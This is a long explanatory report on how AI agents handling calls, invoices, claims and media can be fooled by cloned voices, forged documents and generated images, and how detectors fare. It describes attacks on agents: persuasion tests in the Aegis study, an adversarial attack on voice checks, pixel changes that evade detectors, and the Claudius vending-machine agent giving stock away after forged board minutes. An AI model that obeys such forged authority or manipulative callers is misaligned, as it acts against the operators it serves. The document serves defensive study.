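The formula holds because the probability that a wrong caller produces the evidence is the average of the probabilities for the two groups, weighted by their size. This example uses the earlier figure of 9,500 for V and 3 for S, which was the ratio for a pass when Hong and colleagues' detector was tested on unfamiliar generators. It also assumes that the clones match as well as the customer does. If half of wrong callers use clones, the combined ratio is about 6. A bank that multiplied the two ratios would get 28,500 and trust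 the caller far too much. Even if only one wrong caller in ten used a clone, the combined ratio would be about 30.

### What the telephone does to both checks

An ordinary telephone line makes both checks harder. It carries 8,000 samples a second, which is too few to represent frequencies above 4,000 hertz, so it loses part of sounds such as "s". A codec, the software that compresses speech for transmission, then discards more detail.

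Over a phone line, the verifier has less information to tell one person from another. If the customer enrolled through a good microphone, the verifier must compare a clear recording with a muffled one, which may lower a rightful caller's score. The spoof detector may lose the traces it depends on, and compression can also make genuine speech look suspicious.

According to *Joint Optimization of Speaker and Spoof Detectors for Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification* (2025), the designers of ASVspoof 5 passed some of the test recordings, both genuine and fake, through codecs or a simulated mobile call. A detector therefore can't do well just by treating compression as a sign of fakery.

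Wang and colleagues found that codecs using 8,000 samples per second made spoof detection harder than those using 16,000. A codec based on a neural network made it harder still. It rebuilds speech in much the same way as a speech generator, so genuine speech that has passed through it may carry the same traces as fake speech. They also warn that software for cleaning up noisy calls could have a similar effect, and that the definition of fake speech may have to change. If many genuine calls pass through such software, a detector that looks for these traces will raise more false alarms.

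Training can reduce the damage from compression and background noise. A typical strong ASVspoof entry, which used large pretrained speech models, kept its detection cost below 0.2 on every kind of compression except those involving the neural codec. The error rate of Hong and colleagues' detector rose from 0.83% to 16.24% when the speech was ten times as powerful as the noise. Adding noisy examples to its training lowered the rate under the same conditions to 2.55%.

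### An attack on both checks at once

*Spectral Masking and Interpolation Attack (SMIA)* (Kamel, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an attacker could get a cloned voice past a verifier and a spoof detector together. The attack alters a fake in small ways that people are unlikely to hear, submits it, and uses the system's response to choose the next changes. On ASVspoof recordings from 2019, it succeeded between 30% and 97% of the time, depending on the pairing of verifier and detector. An earlier attack succeeded only 10% and 14% of the time against two of the pairs.

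Running both checks helped in the most resistant pair of detector and verifier. Changes strong enough to fool the detector often made the clone's voice less like the victim's, so the verifier rejected it.

The attack also works only if the bank allows many attempts, since it can submit as many as 300 versions of one recording. NIST's guidelines require systems to impose delays after five or ten consecutive failures and to disable biometric login after 50 or 100. Similar limits on a phone line would interrupt most long searches, unless the attacker could practice on a copy of the same product. All three detectors in the experiment were also an older kind, without the large pretrained models behind the best ASVspoof results. The success rates are therefore a poor estimate of how often the attack would work on a modern line with strict limits.

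The researchers also simulated a phone line, but only for the verifiers, and the attack succeeded in at least 99.5% of those trials. This may be because a verifier for phone customers has to rely on features that survive a phone call, and a good clone copies those features. A noisy or compressed line is therefore more likely to hide a clone from the detector than to stop it from matching the customer's voice.

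None of these experiments shows how often clones get through real phone lines. Kamel, Sood and colleagues cite several large frauds in their survey as evidence that voice authentication is vulnerable. In one of them, from 2019, a cloned voice led a British energy executive to transfer €220,000, but the criminals fooled a person rather than an automated system.

### When an AI agent answers

A caller may not need a convincing voice if the agent can be persuaded. The simulated agents that Li and colleagues built for *Aegis* didn't compare voices. The bank agent asked for a phone number and a security answer, such as a pet's name. The IT help desk asked for an email address and a security answer, and the freight dispatcher asked for a phone number and an account number.

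Li and colleagues tested seven models from OpenAI, Google and the Qwen family. The attacker was another AI model, GPT-4o, which spoke through a speech generator and adapted to the agent's replies. It played five characters, including an impatient customer and a confused elderly person, and tried each of five attack types ten times in each role. Each model therefore faced 250 conversations of at most ten exchanges. GPT-4o also judged from the transcripts whether the attacks had succeeded.

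The researchers ran the tests both with direct access to customer records, where the agent could read the records itself, and with query-only access, where it could only send requests to a program between it and the records. The ranges below run from the most resistant model to the least.

| Attack | What counted as success | Direct access | Query-only access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authentication bypass | Revealing protected information or acting without valid authentication | 9.2–18.0% | 0% |
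| Privacy leakage | Revealing personal or sensitive internal data | 13.6–27.8% | 0% |
| Privilege escalation | Granting an authenticated caller more than policy normally allows | 6.4–27.8% | 3.2–14.8% |
| Data poisoning | Accepting and recording false information | 3.6–18.8% | 7.2–15.2% |
| Resource abuse | Helping with unrelated matters, such as homework | 36.8–71.8% | 44.8–71.2% |

The change of access probably worked because the model no longer decided whether the caller had given the right security answer. An agent that can read the customer's record can see that answer, and a persuasive caller might get it to accept a nearly correct one, give a hint or skip the question.

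The bank's agent instead passes the caller's answer to an authentication program, which compares it with the stored answer and returns a session token if they match. The other tools require this temporary pass before they will show a balance or transfer money. Flattery or threats directed at the model don't change the result of the comparison. The model also can't reveal the stored answer if it has no access to it.

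The experiment recorded no authentication bypasses, but its design nearly guaranteed that result. The judge counted a bypass only if the agent acted without valid authentication. A fraudster who had found the victim's birthplace online could answer correctly and get a valid token, and the judge wouldn't count that as a bypass. The experiment is good evidence for leaving the comparison to a program, but it doesn't show that security questions are safe.

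The sample is small too. If the 250 conversations were spread evenly, each attack type had 50, and an attack that never succeeded in 50 attempts could still have a true success rate of up to about 6%. Some of the published rates, such as 10.4%, don't match a whole number of conversations out of 50, so it isn't clear how Li and colleagues averaged them.

### Why privilege escalation survived

In the privilege-escalation attacks, the attacker started with valid credentials. The program correctly let the attacker in, and the agent then had to decide which requests to grant. If the attacker persuaded the bank agent to request a higher credit limit, the test version of the tool could approve it automatically.

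A bank could deal with this as it dealt with authentication, by moving the decision into a program. The credit tool could refuse any increase above a fixed amount, whatever reason the agent gave. Data poisoning is harder to control this way, because a false delivery note may look just like a real one. Query-only access didn't solve that problem. Five of the seven models accepted false information more often with it than with direct access.

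Resource abuse has the highest success rates but the mildest consequences. An agent that explains photosynthesis to a caller wastes some of the bank's money, whereas one that raises a fraudster's credit limit could cost the bank much more.

Li and colleagues also asked three people to attack the agents that had direct access. The three bypassed authentication in 13.6% to 22.0% of attempts, and did better than the automated attacker against every model. Three attackers are too few for a precise estimate, but the result suggests that the automated tests understated the risk from a skilled caller. The attacker's character made little difference. Female-sounding voices did slightly better in several tests, which Li and colleagues interpret as possible bias, but most differences were one or two percentage points and could easily be chance.

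Other parts of the setup may have made the agents easier to persuade. They were told never to refuse to help or send customers elsewhere, instructions a cautious bank might not give. The models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are no longer current, and newer ones may resist persuasion better. The percentages therefore matter less than the contrast between a check inside the model and one outside it.

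Kamel, Sood and colleagues describe the opposite approach to voice verification, in which a language model with audio input compares recordings to judge whether the speaker is the same. Early versions did worse than specialised verifiers, but newer ones match or beat them on some short recordings. One model can also check the speaker and the words together. However, the caller's speech now reaches a model that follows instructions, so a hidden command like those described in the previous section might influence the verdict.

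### What regulators have said

The July 2025 version of NIST's guidelines forbids using voice comparison for authentication. It allows other biometrics, such as faces and fingerprints, but only together with a physical authenticator, and the system must also offer a non-biometric alternative. The guidelines are for federal agencies and don't bind private banks, but they show that a major standards body considers voice inadequate for authentication.

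Their general objections to biometrics apply well to voice. A false acceptance rate doesn't account for active impersonation, the gap that Hong and colleagues measured. Biometric features also aren't secret, since other people can often obtain them online or without consent, for example by taking a voice sample from a podcast.

Those objections apply to faces too, but a phone call has a further weakness. The guidelines require an organisation that compares biometrics on its own servers to authenticate the sensor or device first and to protect the channel between it and the servers. A bank usually can't do this for an ordinary call from an unknown handset. Authenticating the caller's number would identify the line but not the speaker.

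Singapore's financial regulator has taken a softer approach. The Monetary Authority of Singapore published an information paper on deepfakes in September 2025, after incidents rose at financial institutions around the world, according to Rahmat Lim's *MAS publishes information paper on Cyber Risks Associated with Deepfakes* (2025). The paper warns that deepfakes could defeat voice and face recognition and allow fraudulent transactions, according to *Singapore MAS sounds the alarm on deepfake dangers for FIs*, by the law firm Linklaters. Linklaters describes the paper's measures as recommendations that each firm should adapt to its own risks. A bank in Singapore therefore has a strong reason to review its voice checks, while a US agency that follows NIST has to stop using them for authentication.

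### Keeping voice as a signal

The best argument for keeping voice checks is that many fraudsters won't have a good clone. A voice check can stop an ordinary impostor with no effort from the customer, and a more determined criminal has to find recordings and prepare a fake.

A mismatch can also be stronger evidence than a match. If the verifier rejects 5% of real customers and 17% to 57% of clones, the range in Hong and colleagues' tests, a mismatch is about 3.5 to 11 times as likely from a clone as from the customer. A match, as calculated earlier, is only 1.1 to 2.2 times as likely from the customer as from a clone. It therefore makes sense for a bank to ask for more evidence after a mismatch, but not to ask for less after a match.

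Even that use has drawbacks. A cold, a noisy street or an AI assistant phoning on a customer's behalf can cause a mismatch, so a mismatch can't justify treating the caller as a criminal. Because fraud is rare on most lines, most rejected callers may be honest.

The case for dropping voice as proof of identity is stronger. Customers can't change a stolen voice the way they can change a stolen password. A clone that passes once may pass again, whereas an ordinary impostor depends on luck. The bank may not notice when a new speech generator makes its spoof detector much weaker, because a fake that passes doesn't trigger an alarm. An agent that has recorded "identity confirmed" after a voice match may also stop looking for other signs of fraud.

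How far a phone line can rely on a caller's voice depends on what the caller is asking for. The voice might be enough for a low-risk request, such as blocking a lost card, but it is too weak as evidence for a transfer or a password reset.

Suppose the company in the running example had a voice profile for its supplier, and every fake request used a clone like those in Hong and colleagues' tests. A match would raise the odds that the $50,000 request is genuine from 4:1 to at most about 9:1. The increase would probably be smaller, because the 4:1 odds are already based only on calls that sound like the supplier. A mismatch would lower the odds to between roughly 1:1 and 1:3.

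## Forged documents and pictures in automated processing

A payment agent has to judge whether voices and documents such as invoices are genuine. An invoice is easier to check in one respect, because it contains precise details, such as an order number and a bank account, that someone other than the sender may also have on record.

### How an agent reads a document

Processing usually takes four steps. Text extraction turns the page into words and numbers. Field matching identifies which number is the total and which is the account number. Consistency rules then test whether the items add up to the total, whether the tax fits the stated rate and whether the due date falls after the issue date. Finally, a model assesses whether the document looks genuine and fits the request.

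How much each of these steps matters depends on the document. On a passport, a rule can compare the printed date of birth with the one in the coded lines at the bottom. A photograph of a dented car has almost no text, so the check depends almost entirely on the model's judgement.

Mistakes in the first two steps can keep the later ones from detecting a problem. *From Recognition to Reasoning* (2026) introduces *ReceiptBench*, a collection of 10,000 financial documents for testing whether models can extract and reason about what is on the page. Extra training reduced the number of invented values, but models still had trouble with nested layouts. If a receipt has no total and the model supplies one by adding up the items, the receipt will always pass the rule that compares the total with the items.

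An attacker can also make subtle changes to a document's image that cause a model to give an answer the attacker has chosen, as *Counterfeit Answers* (2025) describes. In one example, a small patch in the corner of an invoice is enough. The two models tested, Pix2Struct and Donut, answer questions directly from the image without a separate extraction step. A person would still read the correct figures on the invoice, so checking the page alone might not explain why the agent paid the wrong amount.

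### Why generated pages pass checks for edited ones

Forgers have traditionally altered part of a genuine document, for example by pasting a new amount over the old one. Many detectors therefore look for a part of the page that doesn't match the rest, such as a digit in a slightly different font or a patch with different image noise.

AI editing makes those mismatches smaller. According to *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of attacks on identity documents, newer tools learn to reproduce the font, spacing and background around the altered text. Some traces may remain in the image noise, but printing and laminating the forgery can suppress them.

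A wholly generated page may have no mismatch, because one process produced every part of it. A detector that searches for the edge of an alteration may therefore fail to flag the page.

Developers also had little suitable training data. Qu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Any AI-Counterfeited Text Image*, compared three earlier public collections of AI-altered text images. Each had fewer than 2,000 fakes, and none included wholly generated pages. Their own collection has 793,731 fakes, including both altered images and wholly generated pages.

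Combining the two older types of detector doesn't solve the problem either. In *Beyond Natural Images*, Fu, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested SICA, a system designed to recognise both document forgery and AI-generated images. It was correct about 53.7% of the time on a test where guessing would score 50%.

### How often detectors catch the fakes

Fu and colleagues tested nine existing detectors, including SICA, on 27,000 document images from 13 AI tools, mixed with equal numbers of genuine ones. The best of the nine averaged 70.2%. A detector the team trained on documents reached 85.3%, though it had the advantage of training material from the same project.

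Many invoices arrive as files created on a computer rather than photographed, and the averages hide how poorly detectors handle them. When Google's Nano Banana 2 altered such files, no detector, including the team's own, scored above 51.1%. One scored 17.5%, meaning it flagged genuine files more often than altered ones.

In a smaller experiment, the team set each detector to raise false alarms on 5% of genuine pictures. The best one then caught 73% of generated photographs of ordinary scenes but only 59% of generated documents. At those rates, a genuine document is about 2.3 times as likely to pass as a generated one (95% divided by 41%). Most of the useful traces were around the text, with few on blank paper. *Field-Localized Forgery Detection for Digital Identity Documents* (2026) similarly found that a detector that examined whole identity documents did no better than chance, while one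 that examined the photograph and text fields separately did much better.

*TextRich* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) tested five detectors on receipts, tables, posters and other images made with OpenAI's GPT-Image-2. Four caught between 8% and 17% of the fakes. The fifth, NPR, caught 81% and raised false alarms on about 3% of genuine images. After JPEG compression, which many websites and messaging services apply automatically, NPR caught almost none of the fakes. All the fakes were PNG files and some of the genuine images were JPEGs, so NPR's score before compression may partly reflect the file format. *TextFake* (2026), a similar benchmark, avoids this problem by saving every image in the same format.

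The same researchers also asked a general-purpose model, Qwen3.5-27B, to judge the images. It caught 85% of the fake receipts and wrongly flagged about 4% of the genuine ones. It caught 7% of the fake tables and wrongly flagged 11% of the genuine ones, so a flagged table was slightly more likely to be genuine than an unflagged one.

General-purpose models vary just as widely. *GPT4o-Receipt* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them on 935 generated receipts and 300 genuine ones. The last column of the table below gives the likelihood ratio of a pass, calculated from the paper's results.

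| Judge | Fakes caught | False alarms | Likelihood ratio of a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.2% | 7.0% | 33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.7% | 2.3% | 5 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 53.0% | 5.7% | 2 |
| Grok 4 | 99.9% | 90.3% | about 90 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 11.4% | 1.7% | 1.1 |
| 30 people | 77.0% | 12.0% | 4 |

Grok 4's ratio has little practical use, because the model accepted fewer than one in ten genuine receipts. The comparison with people isn't quite fair, since they rated only each receipt's appearance and the researchers converted those ratings into verdicts.

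Claude's apparently excellent result may not last. Claude reported a wrong sum on 97% of the fakes, because the image generator had drawn plausible numbers without calculating them. A forger can correct the arithmetic, and the researchers expect this clue to become less useful as generators improve. Their corresponding author works for Scam.ai, which sells fraud detection, though predicting that the clue will become less useful does little to promote its products.

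People do no better than chance at spotting some newer fakes. ChannelNews' *AI Can Fake Receipts In Seconds But Can’t Detect Them, Researchers Warn* reports a study of more than 3,000 documents altered with GPT-Image-2, in which people were right 50.1% of the time. The actuarial firm Milliman reports in *The impact of AI-generated claims and auto insurance fraud* that experienced professionals in its research also scored 50% on photographs of car damage. Sending every doubtful picture to an employee is therefore a weak safeguard if the employee has nothing but the picture to judge from.

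### Expense claims, insurance and new accounts

The most quoted figures on fake receipts come from AppZen, which sells expense-checking software. PYMNTS's *AI-Generated Fake Receipts Now Make Up 71% of Expense Fraud* reports that AI-generated receipts rose from none of the fraudulent documents AppZen flagged in March 2025 to 70.8% by mid-May 2026. *Expenses fraud how to spot an AI generated receipt* (2025), from the English accountants' institute ICAEW, puts the share at about 14% in September 2025.

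The PYMNTS headline overstates the finding. The 70.8% is a share of the fake receipts caught by one company, AppZen. Expense fraud also includes genuine receipts for private purchases. Some of the rise may come from AppZen getting better at recognising AI images. AppZen's co-founder says in Treasury News Network's *Fake Receipts Taken over by Generative AI* that fakes remain a tiny percentage of all receipts.

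The 1,471 generated receipts totaled $148,143, or about $100 each. According to the co-founder, employees deliberately keep the sums below the limit for automatic approval. An agent that approves small claims without further checks would therefore be handling the kind of claim that forgers prefer to submit.

Insurers have better evidence of individual cases than of the overall scale. Aviva (2026) found more than 18,400 suspect claims in 2025, worth £233 million, and says that AI-generated images and altered documents are becoming more common, especially in motor insurance. It doesn't say how many of these claims involved either. The widely repeated figure of a 300% increase in deepfake claims is misleading. As the vendor Ventavid points out, Allianz UK's original figure compared 2021/22 with 2022/23 and covered cases in which people had used ordinary photo-editing apps.

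Allianz UK (2026) describes several recent cases. In one, fraudsters took a photograph of a van from its owner's business page, used AI to add a crack to the bumper, and submitted it with a false repair invoice for about £1,000. Investigators found the original picture online. In another, a customer claimed £80,000 for flood damage to a kitchen that had never flooded. The repair invoices were fake, the property had already needed major renovation, and the reflections in the water didn't match the cupboards.

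Distorted reflections helped expose the fake in the kitchen case, but a better image generator might not have produced them. The original photograph of the van would have exposed the fraud no matter how realistic the crack looked. Allianz caught all of these cases, so they can't show which methods work best against the fraud it missed.

Allianz also received a car insurance application from somebody using a stolen identity and an AI-generated picture of a driving licence. A bank that opens accounts from uploaded documents faces the same risk, although the size of that risk is disputed. *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?* (Vinogradov, 2026) tested publicly available image models and found that they copied the look of identity documents but not their structural and forensic features. This finding is more reassuring for a border officer holding the card than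 for a bank that receives a photograph, in which many of those features are hard to examine.

For damage claims, the law firm Debevoise's *Use of AI-Generated Images for Fake Insurance Claims and Other Frauds* (2026) suggests checks that don't depend on one picture: photographs from several angles, original files, site visits, and live video in which an adjuster tells the claimant where to point the camera. Live video is weaker than a visit because the claimant controls the phone and could inject a fake stream. Debevoise also warns insurers against delaying or wrongly refusing honest claims.

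### The vending machine and the forged board papers

In November 2025, the *Wall Street Journal* let an AI agent called Claudius run a vending machine in its newsroom. Anthropic supplied the model, and the startup Andon Labs built the system. Claudius ordered stock, set prices and talked to staff on Slack. It began with $1,000 and could make purchases of up to $80 on its own, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine*.

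The journalist Joanna Stern describes what happened in an article that the Greek newspaper To Vima republished. Nearly 70 journalists joined the Slack channel and tried to persuade the agent, Claudius, to give away its goods. One made up a company rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat, told Claudius that it was breaking the rule, and demanded that it stop charging. Claudius cut every price to zero. Anthropic then installed a newer model and added a second agent, Seymour Cash, to act as chief executive. For a while, Claudius refused discounts.

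A reporter, Katherine Long, then gave Claudius a PDF purporting to show that the business was a Delaware public-benefit corporation with a mission to bring "fun, joy and excitement" to the newspaper's employees. She added forged board minutes that named people in the Slack channel as directors. According to the minutes, the board had suspended Seymour's power to approve decisions and had temporarily stopped all sales for profit.

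Claudius passed this on to Seymour. The two agents discussed it, Seymour accepted the board's decision, and everything in the machine became free again.

Claudius was supposed to make a profit, and a real board might have had the authority to change that. The papers made it appear that such a board existed. In Stern's account, the agents consulted only each other and did not check with anyone who knew who controlled the business. Andon Labs and Anthropic had set it up, and either could have told them that there was no such board. Seymour's agreement added little, because Seymour had learned of the decision from Claudius.

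Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius may have lost track of its goals because the conversation had grown too long to keep in view. Anthropic also said the model had fewer guardrails than its public products. Both may be true, and current models might be more likely to reject the minutes. But even a careful reader couldn't have established from the PDF who was on the board. The remedy was to let only Andon Labs change who was in charge, whatever documents a customer produced.

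### Why a consistent invoice proves little

Suppose an agent receives an invoice for 40 pumps at $300 each. The goods come to $12,000, tax at 20% adds $2,400, and the total is $14,400. The agent runs eight checks on the document itself, including its sums, dates, fonts and tax number format, and all eight pass.

For example, a genuine invoice might pass each of eight checks 98% of the time, and a clumsy forgery might pass each one half the time. If the results are independent, a genuine invoice passes all eight 85% of the time (0.98^8) and a forgery 0.4% of the time (0.5^8). The likelihood ratio is about 218, which would raise the odds that an invoice is genuine from 4:1 to about 870:1.

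If forgers use a program that works out the whole invoice before drawing it, the tax and total will agree, and the supplier name and font will be the same throughout. A forgery that passes one check will then probably pass the others, so perhaps 90% will pass all eight, compared with 85% of genuine invoices. The likelihood ratio falls to 0.85 ÷ 0.90, or about 0.94, which lowers the odds that an invoice is genuine from 4:1 to 3.8:1. Passing every check is now very slight evidence of forgery, because honest suppliers sometimes make mistakes.

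These numbers are invented, but Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?*, found a similar pattern. They had AI agents replace the holder's name, address and identifying numbers in 47 genuine bank statements, pay stubs and tax forms, which produced 134 forged files. Three people with loan-review experience examined the files without knowing that anyone had altered them.

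Of the reviewers' 132 judgements, 14 identified a real sign of forgery, and all 14 relied on numbers that didn't match. When an account number differed within one file, the reviewers noticed in 9 of 23 cases. When the mismatch was only between files, they noticed in 5 of 78. In the 31 files with no mismatch, they found no real sign of forgery. Their complaints about appearance never identified an edit, and the shading and layout that some reviewers questioned were also in the genuine statements.

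The researchers knowingly left the mismatches in. A forger who replaced each number consistently would have removed the clue behind all 14 successes. The study is small, and most of the 31 consistent files were credit-card statements, so the type of document may explain part of the difference. It included no genuine files, so it can't show how often the reviewers would raise false alarms. The researchers also work for Scam.ai, which has an interest in showing that human review fails.

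Internal checks are still worth running because they take little effort and some forgers are careless. A failed check can be strong evidence of forgery, even when a pass is almost no evidence that the document is real. In the loan study, the original holder's name remained in the hidden bookmarks of some pay stubs. No reviewer mentioned it, but a program could have found it. Metadata, information stored in a file about when and how it was made, can help in the same way, although Milliman warns that fraudsters can easily get around such checks.

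### Checking the issuer's record

A forger can choose nearly everything on an invoice, but he has to include an account from which he can collect the money. If he prints the supplier's real account number, the money goes to the supplier. Checking the account therefore tests the one detail he can't simply make match the rest of the invoice.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that the supplier's bank confirms the supplier owns the account for 95% of genuine invoices and 2% of forged ones, perhaps because a few criminals have opened accounts in the supplier's name. Confirmation is then 47.5 times as likely for a genuine invoice as for a forged one, which raises the odds that the invoice is genuine from 4:1 to 190:1. This one outside check would change the odds far more than eight checks inside the document.

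Different records answer different questions, so a match with one can't stand in for the others.

| Record | What a match supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Company register | The supplier exists | Whether the supplier sent this invoice |
| Purchase order | The company ordered these goods at this price | Whether the goods arrived, and where to send the money |
| Delivery record | The goods arrived | Where to send the money |
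| Company's supplier file | The company already has this account on record | Whether an earlier fraud changed the file |
| Bank's record of the account holder | The account belongs to the supplier | Whether the company owes the money |

The forged invoice for the pumps might match the first three if the criminal had read the supplier's email, but its bank account would not match the supplier file. The same would be true of an invoice from a genuine supplier that has just changed banks, so an agent that finds this mismatch should ask about it rather than allege fraud.

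The agent has to reach these records independently, because the sender chooses any "verification page" link or phone number on the invoice. Ren and colleagues recommend using records confirmed by the issuer or obtained through a trusted channel, but they didn't measure how much fraud such checks would stop.

Some evidence has no issuer who can confirm it. A company can compare a receipt with the statement for its own payment card, but an employee who says she paid in cash may have only the receipt. A photograph of a dented bumper has no issuer either. An insurer can ask the garage whether it did the repair, look for earlier copies of the picture or send someone to see the car, but each of these costs more than reading a file. For a $100 claim, the company may reasonably accept some losses, check a random sample and watch for employees who repeatedly claim just under the limit.

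## Detecting synthetic media from the signal

If nobody else can confirm a photograph or a call, an agent may have to judge it from the signal alone. A detector is a model that scores how likely a picture, video or recording is to be synthetic. Detectors for pictures and video work much like spoof detectors for speech, and both make far more errors on fakes made with unfamiliar software.

### What detectors look for

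A digital camera leaves traces in every photograph. Its sensor adds a little noise, and each point on the sensor records only one colour, so the camera's software fills in the others in a regular pattern. A generated picture never passed through a sensor, so it may lack that pattern, and it may have textures typical of the generator. A new face pasted onto an old picture may have a seam around it or be lit from the wrong side. According to *Fact or Fake?* (Sagar, Bennamoun and colleagues, 2026), early detectors looked for particular cues of this kind, including odd blinking, whereas newer ones learn the differences from examples.

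Detectors can also use the way a video changes over time. *CivicBench* (Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues, 2026) describes detectors that track how the picture changes from frame to frame. Others read motion vectors, which are compression software's records of where each block of the picture has moved. A detector can also compare the lips with the speech. People close their lips to say "b", "m" or "p", so an open mouth at those moments suggests somebody has changed the soundtrack or the face.

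Signs of synthetic audio include an unnatural spread of energy across frequencies, an oddly regular pitch and missing breaths. *Adaptive Compression and Targeted Perturbation* (2026) suggests that some speech detectors depend on faint high-frequency traces, which noise or compression easily removes.

### How detectors learn, and what their scores mean

Developers train a detector on examples labelled genuine or synthetic, adjusting it until its scores separate the two groups. They don't specify which differences matter, so the detector may learn to rely on one that has nothing to do with synthesis.

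Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, tested Skyra, a language model that accepts images and that other researchers had trained to recognise generated video. Skyra receives 16 frames from each clip, each labelled with its time. A version of Skyra detected 34% of one generator's clips when their lengths varied, but 96% when the same generator made every clip about five seconds long. Replacing the times with frame numbers, without changing the pictures, reduced Skyra's average accuracy across nine generators from 68.5% to 54.4%, where guessing scores 50%. In the data released with Skyra, ending at exactly five seconds was correlated with whether a clip was labelled real or generated, so the model had probably learned to use the times to classify clips.

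Researchers often summarise a detector's performance by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen fake gets a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine item. An AUC of 50% is no better than guessing. But AUC measures only the ranking, and a threshold that suits one collection may not suit another. Cakiroglu and colleagues tested six published detectors at thresholds meant to flag 5% of genuine clips, and found that they flagged between 10.6% and 15.1% of real political footage.

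A detector score of 0.9 doesn't necessarily mean a 90% chance that an item is fake. Suppose a detector's scores are accurate on a collection in which half the items are fake. A score of 0.9 then means odds of 9 to 1 that the item is fake, so the score has a likelihood ratio of 9. If only one item in 1,000 is fake, the same score gives odds of 9 to 999, or a chance of less than 1%. Wrong scores near 0 or 1 do the most damage because, as *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* (2026) points out, nobody sends a confidently mislabelled item for review.

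### Fakes from new generators

For a while, the standard warning about detectors was based on results from Deepfake-Eval-2024, a collection of fakes shared on social media. According to *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026), open-source detectors lost about half their AUC on it, and no commercial system reached 90% accuracy. Those fakes are now two years old, and three collections from the second half of 2026 provide more current evidence for video.

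*DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) used clips of one person speaking to a camera, an audience or an interviewer. Liang and colleagues used scenes of wars, disasters and other crises, and started each fake from the first frame of a real video. Cakiroglu and colleagues used political scenes with invented politicians. The table compares how each group of detectors performed on older material and on the new collection.

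| Test | New material | Detectors | AUC on older material | AUC on new material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shykula and colleagues | 271 real and 2,420 generated clips, 7 generators | 9 | 76–94% | 44–70% |
| Liang and colleagues | 1,830 real and 16,056 generated clips, 9 generators | 7 | 68–99% | 41–61% |
| Cakiroglu and colleagues | 2,632 real and 10,800 generated clips, 8 generators | 6 | 62–99% | 45–78% |

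When Liang and colleagues set each of seven detectors to flag 5% of real clips, the detectors caught on average only about 5% of generated ones. An alarm was therefore about as likely for a real clip as for a generated one (a likelihood ratio of about 1).

An average can also hide large differences between generators. One detector in *DF26* had an AUC of 93% on videos from Alibaba's Wan 2.2 but 27% on videos from Google's Veo 3.1, so a company that tested it only on Wan 2.2 would not have known how poorly it performed on Veo 3.1.

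Newer training data can help a great deal, but not against every generator. All nine detectors in *DF26* had learned from a 2019 collection of altered faces. Shykula and colleagues retrained the best one on clips from one recent generator, HunyuanVideo 1.5, and its AUC rose from 77% to 96% on Veo 3.1 but fell from 71% to 70% on Kling 3.0. Retraining on a different generator lowered its average AUC across all the generators. A developer can't easily tell in advance which examples will help with next year's fakes. *Generalized Design Choices for Deepfake Detectors* (2025) describes a sensible way to find out, by training on older generators and testing on newer ones in order of release.

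Shykula et al. and Liang et al. both removed the sound from their clips, so neither tested whether lip movements match speech. A detector for video calls might do better with both sound and picture, but these results are not evidence that it would.

### Compression and re-recording

A fake rarely reaches an agent as the file the generator produced. Liang and colleagues imitated what social media does to videos by recompressing them, halving their width and height, lowering the frame rate and adding a news-style badge. They tested five set-ups of language models trained to recognise generated video. The share of fakes caught fell from 46% to 30% after recompression alone, and to 1.4% after all four changes. Adding only the badge to the recompressed clips cut the share from 30% to 14%, although the badge didn't change the scene.

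Still pictures have the same problem. *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025) tested 17 detectors. Fourteen recognised fewer fakes after the pictures had been sent over the internet, and 16 did worse after the pictures were re-digitised, by photographing a screen or scanning a print. An insurance claimant could re-digitise a picture in a few seconds.

The accuracy of fake speech detectors depends heavily on how the audio was compressed. *Robust Workflow Generation via Adversarial Learning for Audio Deepfake Detection* (Li, Chen and Wei, 2026) tested four single detectors on equal numbers of real and fake recordings. They were right 97% to 98% of the time after MP3 compression, but only 64% to 69% after Opus, a codec common in internet calls, and 55% to 61% after EnCodec, which uses a neural network. The paper's own system, in which a language model chooses the detectors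 to run on each recording, reached 72% on Opus and 67% on EnCodec.

Playing speech through a loudspeaker and recording it again may make detection even harder. A paper from the detection company Neural Defend, *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026), cites EchoFake, a benchmark that includes both real and fake speech re-recorded this way. Detectors that hadn't trained on it had equal error rates of 38% to 56%, and guessing would give 50%. Neural Defend has a product to sell, but these figures come from other researchers.

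### Attackers who adapt

Compression weakens a detector by accident, but an attacker can also alter a file on purpose to evade detection. Cakiroglu and colleagues measured how small that alteration can be. They changed each pixel's brightness values, which range from 0 to 255, by at most 1, too little for a viewer to notice. After this change, none of the six published detectors flagged more than 4.5% of the generated clips.

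The same small changes can make genuine footage look fake, which Cakiroglu and colleagues call framing. Four of the six detectors flagged nearly every real clip after a change of 1. If an agent rejects whatever its detector flags, someone who could alter a customer's genuine video on its way to an insurer could get an honest claim refused.

A clip keeps its label as long as its margin, the distance between its score and the threshold, is larger than the attack's reach, which is how far the attack can move the score. In these tests, reach grew almost in proportion to the size of the change. For example, if a fake scores 6 points above the threshold and each step of brightness moves the score by 2 points, the fake stays flagged until the changes exceed three steps. For one published detector, the typical fake would have escaped detection after a change of 0.08 of a step, which is less than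 the smallest change a file can hold.

The researchers used this to build a more robust detector, Tau-Anchor. They took an image model already trained on attacked pictures, trained it further on attacked real and generated clips, and pushed the scores of the fakes nearest the threshold further above it. With a threshold that flagged 5% of real clips, Tau-Anchor caught 78% of unaltered fakes and 67% of fakes altered by up to two steps. An alarm was about 13 times as likely for an altered fake as for an unaltered real clip. Framing at two steps raised the false alarm rate from 8% to 14% on the clips the team attacked.

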